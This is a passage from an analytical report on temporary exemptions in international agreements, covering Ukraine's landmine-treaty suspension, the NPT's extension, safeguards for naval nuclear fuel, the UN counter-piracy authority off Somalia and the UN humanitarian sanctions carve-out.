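In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament voted instead to suspend the treaty for the duration of the war. The Ukrainian news site prm.ua reports that 299 members voted in favour and that an explanatory note cites the right of self-defence under the UN Charter. Other treaty members have objected that the treaty does not permit suspension. The text strongly supports them, because it contains no suspension clause, bans reservations and applies "under any circumstances". Ukraine also has a strong practical argument, since it is fighting an invader that never accepted the ban. In effect,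 it has granted itself an exemption that lasts until the war ends, with no fixed date.

### Would a built-in exemption have kept them in?

A nine-year deferral like the one the United States wanted would not have helped the five governments that left. It would have ended in 2006, or a few years later if it had started at ratification, long before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. These governments left because their security had worsened, not because they had needed more time to comply in the 1990s.

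A wartime exemption, like the "temporary arrangement" that delegates rejected at Oslo, would have suited Ukraine. The government could have notified other members, stated which rules it was suspending and reported on its use of mines, much as it does when it derogates from human rights treaties. Members could then have debated how Ukraine used the exemption instead of whether it could claim one.

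The same clause would have helped the other five states little, because they were at peace. They had destroyed their stockpiles, and an army needs to buy mines, store them and train with them before it is attacked. To keep these states in the treaty, an exemption would have had to allow this in peacetime whenever a government judged itself seriously threatened. It would have lasted as long as Russia remained dangerous, which could be decades. Countries with hostile neighbours elsewhere could have claimed the same exemption.

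Such a clause would have had some value, because the five states would have kept their other duties and might have found it easier to return to full compliance. But it would have kept them in the treaty by permitting most of what the treaty forbids. The five withdrawals also amount to only about 3 percent of the 2017 membership, and Norway, which borders Russia too, has remained. An exemption open to every member might have tempted some governments that were unwilling to accept the political consequences of leaving.

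All five states still belong to the 1996 protocol. Its deferral expired in 2007 and they cannot declare a new one, so any antipersonnel mines they lay must be detectable, and those laid outside marked areas must also self-destruct.

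## Nuclear weapons: the 25-year treaty term and the exemption for submarine fuel

Unlike the Mine Ban Treaty, whose drafters refused to exempt any state, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets five members keep nuclear weapons but forbids the other 185 or so to have them. The NPT took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

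A second, less familiar exemption lets a member without nuclear weapons withdraw nuclear material from international inspection while using it to fuel a military submarine. No state has done this yet, but Australia, Brazil and South Korea are negotiating the terms.

### Five nuclear-armed members and the duty to negotiate

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. Article II bars every other member from making or acquiring nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not prohibit these five from keeping theirs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

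Article VI, the counterpart of this privilege, obliges all members to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline for disarmament and appoints nobody to judge whether the negotiations are serious. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must conclude such negotiations as well as hold them. Members still endorse the duty in words, and a paper from a 2024 preparatory meeting, published by the United Nations, records their view that carrying out Article VI is essential to the treaty's credibility.

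The five states' privilege is only loosely a time-limited exemption, because the 25-year term applied to the whole treaty. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy, West Germany and others hesitated to give up nuclear weapons forever before they knew how the treaty would work. Under the compromise in Article X, a conference would meet after 25 years to decide, by a majority of all members, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods".

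Article X did not offer the option of ending the treaty, and negotiators left open what would happen if no proposal won a majority. If the treaty had lapsed, the five nuclear-weapon states would have kept their weapons and lost the other members' promise not to build any. The 25-year term therefore pressured the five only by threatening to release the other members from that promise, and a non-nuclear state with a dangerous neighbour had as much reason to fear this as the five did.

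### The options in 1995

The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995, with Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka as president. Governments had discussed three ways to extend the treaty.

| Option | What would have followed | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | The treaty continues, with no further decision on its duration | The United States, Russia, the UK, France and their allies; over 100 states sponsored a Canadian draft |
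| One fixed period | One more term, after which the treaty would probably end, because Article X provides for only one extension conference | Venezuela at first, and a few others |
| Rolling periods | Successive terms of 25 years, with a conference at the end of each | Indonesia and ten other states, most of them non-aligned |

Mexico also submitted a draft that combined indefinite extension with specific steps towards disarmament.

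The rolling option would have given its supporters less leverage than it seems to. Under the Indonesian draft, each new term would have begun automatically unless a majority of members decided otherwise, so deadlock would have kept the treaty in force. The five nuclear-weapon states would still have had to defend their record before a conference that could end the treaty, though few governments would have wanted to end it.

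The United States campaigned for indefinite extension for about two years, and its chief envoy, Thomas Graham, visited dozens of capitals. Some governments changed position under this pressure. Venezuela's ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, had argued for a 25-year extension and resigned after his government supported an indefinite one. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, met in Bandung, Indonesia, during the conference but could not agree on a common policy.

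The United States and the other four nuclear-weapon states in the treaty also made promises. In January 1995 President Clinton extended the US moratorium on nuclear testing and dropped a demand that states be able to leave a future test ban easily after ten years. In April all five gave assurances, most of them with exceptions, that they would not use nuclear weapons against the treaty's non-nuclear members.

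South Africa, which had dismantled its own small arsenal, helped to find a compromise. It supported indefinite extension but wanted it paired with a set of disarmament principles and stronger reviews. Egypt and other Arab states objected to making the treaty permanent while Israel remained outside it, so the compromise also had to address the Middle East.

The conference adopted the package on 11 May without a vote. Members agreed to hold a review every five years, with more preparation beforehand. They also agreed on principles that called for a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, early talks on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. The extension decision stated that a majority supported continuing the treaty indefinitely. A separate resolution, sponsored by the United States, Russia and the UK, called for a Middle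 East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

By avoiding a vote, Dhanapala also avoided a dispute over whether the ballot would be secret. Opponents could state their objections afterwards without having to oppose the decision in a vote they would probably have lost.

Many non-aligned governments regard the parts of the package as inseparable. But the extension took effect at once, while the disarmament promises depended on later action by the five nuclear-weapon states. The package contained no provision to reopen the extension if those states did not act.

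### Two readings of the extension

Both sides deny that the 1995 decision gave the five nuclear-weapon states a right to keep their weapons permanently. In a joint statement in January 2022, the five reaffirmed their duties under Article VI. On their reading, the treaty never allowed permanent possession, and Article VI binds them equally whether or not the treaty has an end date. There is a good argument that permanence helps disarmament, because a government is less likely to give up its weapons if its neighbours may soon be free to build some. Individual leaders have occasionally made stronger claims. In 2007, Tony Blair told the British parliament that the treaty gave the UK a right to possess nuclear weapons.

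The Non-Aligned Movement also holds that the treaty's indefinite extension does not mean the five nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons indefinitely. It complains that the extension removed other members' leverage over the five, who before 1995 had needed the consent of a majority to keep a treaty they valued highly.

Global warhead counts are only a rough test of these interpretations. Estimates for the mid-1990s are especially uncertain because Russia published no total.

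| Year | Approximate warheads worldwide | The treaty's duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 38,000 | 25-year term begins |
| 1986 | 70,000 | Nine years of the term left |
| 1995 | 30,000–40,000 | Extended indefinitely |
| January 2025 | 12,241 | No end date |

The last figure comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, as cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The United States and Russia hold about nine-tenths of these warheads, and the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty hold only about 500.

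Nuclear arsenals nearly doubled in the first sixteen years of the term, so it did not stop the arms race. They then shrank by more than 3,000 warheads a year until 1995, and by between 600 and 900 a year over the next thirty years. The steepest cuts came with the end of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow had thousands of weapons they no longer wanted. Neither the term nor its removal explains much of the trend, although a supporter of the non-aligned view could blame the slowdown on the leverage lost when the term was removed. China's arsenal has grown from a few hundred warheads in 1995 to about 600.

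The promises of 1995 provide a better test, because the five made them to win the extension. They kept the first one on time, at least on paper, when states completed the test ban treaty in 1996. China had tested a weapon four days after the extension, though, and France had resumed testing in September 1995. The treaty has never taken effect; the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Thirty years after the conference, governments had not begun negotiating the ban on producing material for weapons. In 2000 the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, again without a date.

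This record partly supports the non-aligned view. The approaching 1995 decision led the five nuclear-weapon states to make concessions within a few months, including one on testing that Washington had previously resisted. Other states had no comparable decision to offer them at later review conferences.

### The review conference of 2026

The eleventh review conference ended on 22 May 2026, after four weeks, without an agreed document. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* reports that this was the third failure in a row. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called it "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

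The draft would have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010. *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (Arms Control Association, 2026) attributes the draft's failure to wording on Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each broke down over a single regional issue. On his account, the failures are poor evidence of a general quarrel about disarmament.

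Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) places more of the blame on the five nuclear-weapon states, citing the Iran war and their unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. The drafts support this view. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February, and an early draft called directly on the two governments to negotiate a successor. Geo News reports that the final version left this out, so even a consensus on that text would have asked less of the two countries.

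During the 2026 conference, Brazil (2026) argued that the central test of any review since 1995 is whether members are prepared to reaffirm and advance the disarmament commitments behind Article VI. The conference did not even reaffirm those commitments. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) argues that members still strongly support the treaty in speeches but do too little to carry it out. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that six months later members were still divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

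The failure had no legal consequence for the five nuclear-weapon states. Under the Indonesian proposal, the second 25-year term would have ended in 2020, and members would have had to hold another conference with the power to end the treaty. They would almost certainly have let it continue, because most depend on it for their security. But the United States and Russia would have had more reason to offer something in return, as they did in 1995.

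Non-nuclear states have since looked for other ways to put pressure on nuclear-armed states. In 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The 1995 decision made the NPT permanent, which removed the only date at which other members could collectively reconsider the five states' privilege. That privilege is still legally supposed to end through disarmament, but this depends on negotiations that the five can delay indefinitely.

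### How a state can take submarine fuel out of inspection

Article III of the NPT requires non-nuclear members to accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promptly detect any diversion of uranium or plutonium to weapons. The treaty bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy, and the safeguards cover material in "peaceful nuclear activities". A submarine reactor is neither an explosive nor a peaceful activity, so the negotiators of the standard safeguards agreement had to decide how to treat its fuel.

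Their answer is paragraph 14 of the model agreement, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/153. Individual states' agreements usually repeat it as Article 14. It works as follows:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the planned military activity. It must make clear that it has not promised, for example to a supplier, to use the material only for peaceful purposes. It must also make clear that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives while safeguards are suspended.
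2. The state and the IAEA agree an arrangement that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. While the arrangement is in use, the state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.
4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the state puts the material back into a peaceful activity.

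The IAEA must give its agreement "as promptly as possible". It can negotiate over timing, procedures and reporting, but it does not approve the military activity and has no right to classified information about it.

Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use, but the paragraph sets no date by which a state must return it. It also does not specify whether used fuel from a retired submarine is still part of a military activity while in a naval store. A government could argue that it is, and keep inspectors away from the fuel long after the submarine has stopped sailing.

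This exemption has a condition instead of an end date. By contrast, the treaty does not require the five nuclear-armed states to put their naval fuel under inspection at all.

### The gap in verification

IAEA inspectors normally count and measure nuclear material at fixed sites and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They cannot do this on a submarine that spends months at sea in secret, and navies classify the design of the reactor and its fuel.

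The fuel in one American or British nuclear submarine could be enough for several bombs. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and outside estimates put the fuel in each submarine reactor at a few hundred kilograms. Both navies use weapons-grade uranium, which allows a reactor to run for the life of the submarine without refuelling.

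In April 2026, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said inspectors would need a technical way to confirm that the material loaded before departure is still there and unchanged when a submarine returns to port (Financial News, 2026). This might work well for a sealed reactor. A submarine that still runs must still have its fuel, so diverting fuel from a working vessel would be difficult to hide from its crew, let alone from a foreign supplier.

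The harder stages are probably before and after the voyages. A country that makes its own fuel has to process uranium, fabricate fuel and store spares on land, in facilities that may contain military secrets. If the exemption begins when uranium enters such a plant, much more material is exempt from inspection than if it begins when the fuel goes into the submarine. A similar question is when inspection resumes after workers remove the used fuel.

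### Negotiations with Australia, Brazil and South Korea

Canada planned a fleet of nuclear-powered submarines in the late 1980s and would have had to use paragraph 14, but it cancelled the plan in 1989. No country has concluded an arrangement under that paragraph, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Three countries are now discussing one.

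| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 14 of its safeguards agreement | Article 13 of a joint agreement with Argentina | Article 14 of its safeguards agreement |
| Fuel | Weapons-grade uranium, supplied in sealed reactors | Low-enriched uranium, with fuel made in Brazil | Imported uranium enriched to 20 percent or less, with fuel made in Korea |
| First submarine expected | Early 2030s | 2038 | Mid-2030s |
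| Talks with the IAEA | Since 2021 | Since 2022 | First consultation in October 2026 |

Under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with the United Kingdom and the United States, Australia plans a fleet of eight submarines. It will first buy complete submarines and later build its own around reactors that arrive as welded units. According to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, a supporting agreement in force since January 2025 prohibits the two partners from transferring the nuclear material until Australia has an Article 14 arrangement in place. Because the sale depends on this exemption, Australia has a strong reason to settle the terms in time.

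The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reported that by November 2024 the two sides were discussing when the arrangement would apply, how long it would last, when safeguards would resume, and how inspectors could check the material before it entered the arrangement. They held further discussions in Australia in March 2026 and had not finished by June, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Any other business (AUKUS partners' update)* (2026). IAEA staff have meanwhile visited relevant sites and taken environmental samples.

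Brazil has pursued a nuclear submarine for decades. Its safeguards agreement provides for "special procedures" in place of ordinary safeguards. According to a 2022 Brazilian working paper published by the United Nations, these apply while nuclear material powers submarines or prototypes. IAEA (2024) records that Brazil told the agency in December 2021 that it wanted to negotiate these procedures, and the two have held regular consultations since 2022. The inspectors include the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine agency.

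Brazil is under less time pressure. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that its first nuclear submarine, the Álvaro Alberto, is 13 years late and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year.

South Korea asked to begin talks in September 2026, ten months after the United States approved its programme. The IAEA's first report, which its board discussed in November, was favourable, and technical talks will continue through 2027. A Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the United States would not provide nuclear material if the consultations went badly.

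The three programmes carry different risks. Australia would receive material directly usable in a bomb, but it would arrive in a sealed reactor, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. Brazil's fuel would need much more enrichment before anyone could use it in a weapon, but Brazil has its own enrichment plant. South Korea will import its uranium and make the fuel at home, so its arrangement will need to cover more work on land than Australia's.

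### The dispute over AUKUS

The AUKUS governments say the drafters of the NPT foresaw nuclear-powered submarines and that Article 14 exists for this purpose. In a reply to China, *Transfer of the nuclear materials in the context of AUKUS* (Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, 2026), they add that the treaty permits transfers at any level of enrichment, provided the transfers comply with the relevant safeguards. They promise that inspectors will be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden any nuclear activity.

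China rejects this. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the plan involves an unprecedented transfer of reactors and weapons-grade uranium from nuclear-armed states to a non-nuclear one, and contravenes the treaty's object and purpose. In an earlier statement, the ministry argued that the current safeguards system cannot effectively cover this material. Russia agrees with much of the criticism. In *AUKUS Poses Nuclear Proliferation Threat* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov accuses the IAEA's leadership of yielding to American and British pressure.

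China and Russia have nuclear-powered submarines and would face the Australian ones in a war, so they have a stake in the matter. But other governments have doubts too. In 2024 Indonesia organised a discussion of naval propulsion at a preparatory meeting for the review conference. Members' views diverged there, as Delaflora Cassol and Revill (2025) explain in *Strengthening NPT Safeguards Regime Naval Nuclear Propulsion Development*. In its *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11* (2026), the European Union takes a more guarded position than either side. It notes Australia's promises but asks for full consideration of any risk that the plan might help weapons spread.

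The AUKUS governments have the better legal argument, because Paragraph 14 expressly provides for military uses that the treaty does not ban and sets no limit on enrichment. China's argument about verification is stronger than its legal one, since nobody has yet shown in practice that inspectors can follow naval fuel through its whole life without seeing classified equipment. The promise that the IAEA will be able to confirm non-diversion depends on an arrangement that the parties have not finished writing.

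The two sides also disagree about who should decide on safeguards arrangements for submarines. China wants all IAEA members to take part through an intergovernmental process. It repeated this demand over South Korea in November 2026, when its ambassador, Li Song, told the board that technical talks between the IAEA and Seoul were not enough. The United States answered that the IAEA already has authority to negotiate such arrangements, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The AUKUS governments argue in FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) that political interference would weaken the agency's independence.

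Both Australia and the IAEA say the director general will send the finished arrangement to the 35-member Board of Governors for "appropriate action". This phrase does not specify whether the board must approve the text or may only take note of it. A board vote would give other governments one chance to object to the terms. China's proposal would give many more governments a say, but it could let opponents delay an exemption that Australia has a legal right to seek.

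The first arrangement will affect later ones, whatever the board does. An analysis in InDepthNews warns that the Australian and Brazilian terms will set precedents for every non-nuclear state that wants such submarines. Brazil told the 2026 review conference that there should be no single model, and the AUKUS governments have said much the same. Programmes differ, but if one country receives lenient terms, it will be hard to reject them as a precedent when the next country applies.

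### Why the exemption needs no renewal

The model agreement does not require the IAEA and a government to renew an arrangement they have concluded under paragraph 14. How long the arrangement lasts depends on the use of the material, which the government controls. European governments, by contrast, must send a letter to prolong their border checks.

Submarine fuel can stay outside ordinary safeguards for decades. The reactor of an American Virginia-class submarine, the type that Australia plans to buy first, should run for about 33 years on its original fuel. If the last of Australia's eight submarines enters service in the early 2050s with a similar reactor, some of Australia's submarine fuel will be outside ordinary safeguards until the 2080s. Storing the used fuel could extend this further. Stratfor's *Canberra, London Sign 50-Year Submarine Treaty Amid AUKUS Review* (2025) reports that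 Australia and the UK signed a 50-year treaty to support their joint work on the submarines, so they expect the work to last at least that long.

Each batch of submarine fuel may eventually return to inspection. But if a navy keeps replacing old submarines with new ones, the country will always have some nuclear material outside safeguards. The navy then depends on the exemption permanently, even though the government can truthfully call each suspension temporary.

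The agreement that contains the exemption has no end date either. Under the IAEA model, it remains in force for as long as the state belongs to the NPT. Before 1995, a decision to end that treaty would also have ended the agreement, including the exemption and the ordinary inspections.

Australia and the IAEA could still write limits into their arrangement. They might set a maximum period for each reactor, require inspections to resume when used fuel leaves the submarine, or review the terms every few years. Reviews would help little if the suspension continued whenever the parties failed to agree. Safeguards could instead resume on a fixed date unless both sides extended the suspension, but a navy is unlikely to accept a date on which inspectors could demand access to a submarine still in service. Requiring inspections to resume when the fuel is removed is easier to enforce, because the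 submarine is then in port and no longer needs the fuel.

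## Features that separate exemptions that ended from those that lasted

An exemption is most likely to end if it expires by default and the beneficiary cannot renew it alone. The arrangements for submarine fuel have neither feature. But even an exemption with both features may last, because the governments that decide on renewal sometimes want to keep it.

The table compares the cases on the features most likely to explain their outcomes. The last two rows, on Somali piracy and humanitarian aid, provide a check on the pattern in the others.

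| Case | Length of term | Default at expiry | Who decides | Can the beneficiary block an ending? | Is progress measurable? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacekeepers' immunity | 1 year | Ends | Security Council, by nine votes | No | No | Lapsed, partly replaced |
| War crimes opt-out (France, Colombia) | 7 years | Ends | Nobody; renewal is impossible | No | No | Lapsed |
| Smallpox virus stocks | 3 years from 1999; none since 2002 | Continues since 2002 | World Health Assembly, by consensus | Yes | No | Renewed without end |
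| Schengen border checks (six longest-running) | 6 months; up to 3 years since 2024 | Ends | The government concerned | Yes, by renewing | Partly | Renewed without end |
| Derogations by the UK, France and Turkey | None in the treaties | Continues | The government, subject to the courts | Yes, unless a court objects | No | Partly replaced |
| Derogations by Israel and Ukraine | None in the treaties | Continues | The government, subject to the courts | Yes, unless a court objects | No | Renewed without end |
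| Chemical weapons (US, Russia) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Ends | The treaty's members, up to the final date | Not lawfully | Yes, in tonnes | Overran, then ended |
| Landmine deferral of 1996 | 9 years | Ends | Nobody; renewal is impossible | No | Not by outsiders | Lapsed |
| US landmine request at Oslo | 9 years sought | Never in force | Other delegations | No | No | Refused |
| Nuclear treaty's 25-year term | 25 years | Left open | A majority of members | Not alone | Warheads, but with no target | Made permanent |
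| Submarine fuel | No fixed limit | Continues | The state, on terms agreed with the IAEA | Yes | No | Not yet used |
| Somali piracy authority | 6 months, then usually 1 year | Ends | Security Council, with Somalia's consent | No | Yes, in attacks | Lapsed |
| Humanitarian exemption | 2 years | Ends | Security Council | No | Partly | Made permanent |

### Why power alone does not predict the outcome

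A state's power only partly explains whether it kept its exemption. Power best explains the case of the smallpox stocks, because nobody can take them from the United States and Russia. It explains the peacekeepers' immunity worst, because the United States lost that immunity in 2004, when no other country had comparable military or economic power.

The United States had or sought an exemption in five of the cases. Its immunity for peacekeepers lapsed, its smallpox stocks remain, it finished destroying its chemical weapons after the deadline, the Oslo delegates refused its request for a landmine exemption, and the nuclear treaty became permanent. American power cannot explain these different results, since the United States was a superpower throughout. Austria, Denmark and Norway, which have far less influence, have kept border checks for more than ten years.

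How much a state's power helps it keep an exemption depends on the voting rules, since a veto can block a decision to end an exemption but cannot force a renewal. Power also helps a state find a substitute, as the United States did when its general immunity lapsed. Power may therefore predict whether a state will find protection elsewhere better than it predicts whether a particular exemption will survive.

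### The default at expiry

Expiry by default best explains the end of the peacekeepers' immunity, because abstentions alone were enough to prevent renewal. It explains border checks least well, since they also expire by default but a government can renew them by sending a letter.

The default therefore has to be considered together with who decides on renewal. Excluding the two check cases, four exemptions in the table expired by default and could not lawfully be extended by the beneficiary alone: the peacekeepers' immunity, the war crimes opt-out, the landmine deferral and the chemical weapons stockpiles. All four ended, although the largest chemical stockpiles ended years late. The smallpox stocks, the long-running border checks and the Israeli and Ukrainian derogations lack one or both features, and all have lasted.

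The British, French and Turkish derogations are exceptions, because they ended even though the treaties set no end date for them. A court ruling led Britain to give up one of its derogations, while France and Turkey moved some emergency powers into ordinary law at about the time their emergencies ended. A government may be willing to give up an exemption it controls if it can keep enough of its powers in another form.

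Whether an exemption expires by default may only reflect how much opposition it faces, since governments strong enough to insist on an expiry date may also be strong enough to refuse renewal. The peacekeepers' immunity offers some evidence against this. In 2002 the Council rejected automatic renewal but approved the exemption unanimously, and it renewed the exemption the next year. Opposition strong enough to stop it appeared only in 2004, after the membership had changed. The expiry date let these later opponents end an exemption that the original members had accepted. For the war crimes opt-out and the landmine deferral, it is much harder to separate the effect of the default from that of the opposition.

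### Threats that persist

Some exemptions may last because the danger lasts. Ukraine's derogation best fits this explanation, since parliament keeps extending martial law during a full-scale invasion. Colombia's war crimes opt-out is the strongest counterexample, because it expired on schedule in 2009 while the country's armed conflict continued.

France allows a closer comparison because it used both a derogation and border checks against terrorism after the Paris attacks of 2015. The derogation ended in November 2017, when terrorism was still a serious danger, but the checks have continued. The threat was much the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The government gave up relatively little by ending the derogation because a new law preserved milder versions of several powers. It had no comparable replacement for border checks.

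A government's account of a threat is weak evidence of why an exemption lasts, because the government can cite a new threat when the first has faded.

### Dependence that builds up

An exemption may also become harder to end as laws, budgets and institutions adapt to it. Israel's derogation is the best example, because other Israeli laws rely on the underlying state of emergency.

Border checks fit this explanation worst. A government can lift them quickly without replacing a weapon or rewriting a body of law, as Slovenia did in June 2026, but other governments have kept theirs for a decade. Ministers fear blame if they lift checks and an attack follows, but that fear is present from the first day rather than building up over years.

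A beneficiary's dependence on an exemption can also shrink over time. Whether the exemption ends depends on whether the beneficiary spends the term preparing to do without it. The United States and Russia had fewer chemical weapons left with each year of their extensions, while smallpox researchers kept finding further uses for the virus.

### The authority to pursue pirates in Somali waters

Pirates attacked more than 1,000 vessels off Somalia between 2005 and 2011 and hijacked over 200 of them, according to *Somali Piracy in 2026 is Not Just a Resurgence* (2026), an analysis from RUSI, a British defence research institute. Foreign navies could chase pirates on the high seas but were not allowed to follow them into Somalia's territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast. Somalia had practically no navy after the state collapsed in 1991, so pirates used this zone as a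 refuge, according to Reva and Walker's *Is Somali piracy finally under control?* (2022).

In June 2008 the Security Council authorised states that cooperated with the Somali government to enter Somali waters and use "all necessary means" against piracy. The United Nations announced that the authority would last six months and that Somalia consented. In November Somalia itself asked for another twelve months, according to a Security Council resolution from late that year. The Council kept renewing the authority, always unanimously. The countries whose navies could now enter Somali waters benefited most, though Somalia also gained from the patrols.

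Pirates had not hijacked a ship for ransom since March 2017, and by 2021 Somalia wanted the Security Council's anti-piracy authorization to end. Security Council Report's *Somalia* (2021) describes the negotiations over how long to renew it. The United States, which drafted the resolution, proposed twelve months, and Somalia then suggested two. The United States offered six months as a compromise, while EU members of the Council still wanted twelve, and they eventually agreed on three.

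Both sides relied on the absence of pirate attacks. Somalia said it showed that the authority had achieved its purpose. France warned that the short renewal could create a "security vacuum", according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2608 (2021), Security Council Renews Authorization* (2021). The absence of attacks could not settle the argument, because there would be none whether the pirates had given up or the patrols were deterring them. Measurable progress helps end an exemption only if governments agree beforehand what the figures would prove. This was easy for chemical weapons, since zero tonnes meant the declared stockpile was gone.

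Somalia had other reasons. Its ambassador, Abukar Dahir Osman, said the country wanted to arrange maritime cooperation directly with individual partners. He also complained that continued "militarization" of Somali waters had nothing to do with piracy, and drew attention to illegal fishing.

Somalia could insist on ending the exemption because the Council had repeatedly affirmed that it needed the government's written consent. In the final resolution, the Council said it would consider further renewals "upon the request of the Somali authorities". Somalia (2022) told the Council in a letter of 26 February that it no longer requested renewal. The Kenya Times reported that the deadline passed on 3 March without a vote or announcement.

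The lapse is strong evidence against an explanation based on power alone. Reva and Walker list the United States, the United Kingdom and France among the supporters of renewal. All three have vetoes, but they could not use them to extend an authority that expired by default, and the Somali government, which opposed renewal, had very little naval power. The case also narrows the argument about dependence, because the European Union had come to depend on the exemption but Somalia, whose consent was essential, had not. The EU had extended Operation Atalanta, its naval mission off Somalia, expecting the Council to renew. After the lapse, the mission's ships and aircraft had to stay outside Somali waters and airspace.

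Piracy has since returned. RUSI counts six commercial ships seized between late April and September 2026, compared with three in roughly the previous 14 years. The International Maritime Bureau attributed all eight hijackings worldwide in the first nine months of 2026 to Somali pirates, but said their activity remained below the scale of 2008–2013 (cited in PortNews, *Global piracy drops to lowest level since 1992 with 51 incidents*, 2026).

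The end of the Council's authority is probably not the main cause, because the surge began four years later. RUSI points to the transfer of warships to the Strait of Hormuz and the waters off Yemen, heavier traffic past Somalia, and shipping companies that had relaxed their precautions. None of the six ships had armed guards. The lapse could still hinder rescues, since the pirates held all six ships off the coast of Puntland, a semi-autonomous region of Somalia.

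Somalia can still invite foreign forces. In August 2026 the Turkish navy and the Somali army freed the cargo ship MV Latuf after a ten-day operation in which 14 pirates died, according to ABC Color's *Somalia condena el resurgimiento de la piratería* (2026). Such cooperation partly replaces the Council's general permission, but Somalia decides whom to admit. The Council also reduced foreign states' authority further during the surge in piracy. On 30 November it renewed separate sanctions on the militant group Al-Shabaab but removed states' authority to inspect ships in Somali territorial waters, allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) reports.

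### The humanitarian exemption from sanctions

UN sanctions freeze the assets of listed people and groups and restrict the supply of money or goods to them. Aid agencies can break these rules unintentionally if a listed group benefits from their work. In December 2022 the Security Council therefore permitted the payments and supplies needed for humanitarian aid under all its asset freezes. Part of this exemption had the same kind of time limit as the security exemptions in this report, although its purpose is humanitarian.

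The exemption in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2664 (2022)* (2022) had no end date for most sanctions, but the Council limited it to two years for those on Al-Qaida and Islamic State. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution Extending the Application of Resolution 2664* (2024) explains that China, France, Russia, India and Kenya had doubts about applying the exemption to these sanctions, while the UK, Brazil, Mexico and Norway wanted them covered. Fourteen members voted for the resolution, and India abstained because it feared that terrorist groups would misuse the exemption.

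Members could test that fear during the two years. According to The Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024), humanitarian organisations, governments and UN sanctions experts reported no evidence that the exemption had diverted aid or significantly increased what listed groups gained from it. Meanwhile, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU had added similar exemptions to their own sanctions.

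In November 2024 the United States and Switzerland proposed to continue the exemption indefinitely. Russia wanted another two-year term and stronger wording on monitoring. It objected to the second draft before the deadline, which stopped the text from going forward to a vote. The sponsors kept the indefinite term but added references to abuse by terrorist groups. They also strengthened the duty on aid agencies, which must now make reasonable efforts to "eliminate or in any event minimize" any benefit to listed groups. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 6 December, three days before the exemption's two-year term ended.

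The minutes in the UN Security Council's *General issues relating to sanctions* (2024) record members' reasons for making the exemption permanent. The US representative said there was no "concrete evidence of significant aid diversion" and that aid agencies, banks and suppliers needed predictable rules. China agreed that the change would give aid providers more certainty. Russia welcomed the added safeguards and called for strict monitoring.

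This evidence was not conclusive. Some of it came from organisations that wanted the exemption to continue, and diversion is hard to detect in areas that armed groups control. A permanent exemption is also harder to correct if abuse appears later, because ending it will require a new Council resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Under Russia's proposal, the exemption would still have expired unless the Council renewed it. But a failed renewal could have disrupted aid in countries where more than 100 million people needed it.

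On balance, the Council had good reasons for its decision. It had identified a specific risk, waited for evidence and kept monitoring in place. By contrast, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent in 1995, before they could see whether the promised disarmament would follow.

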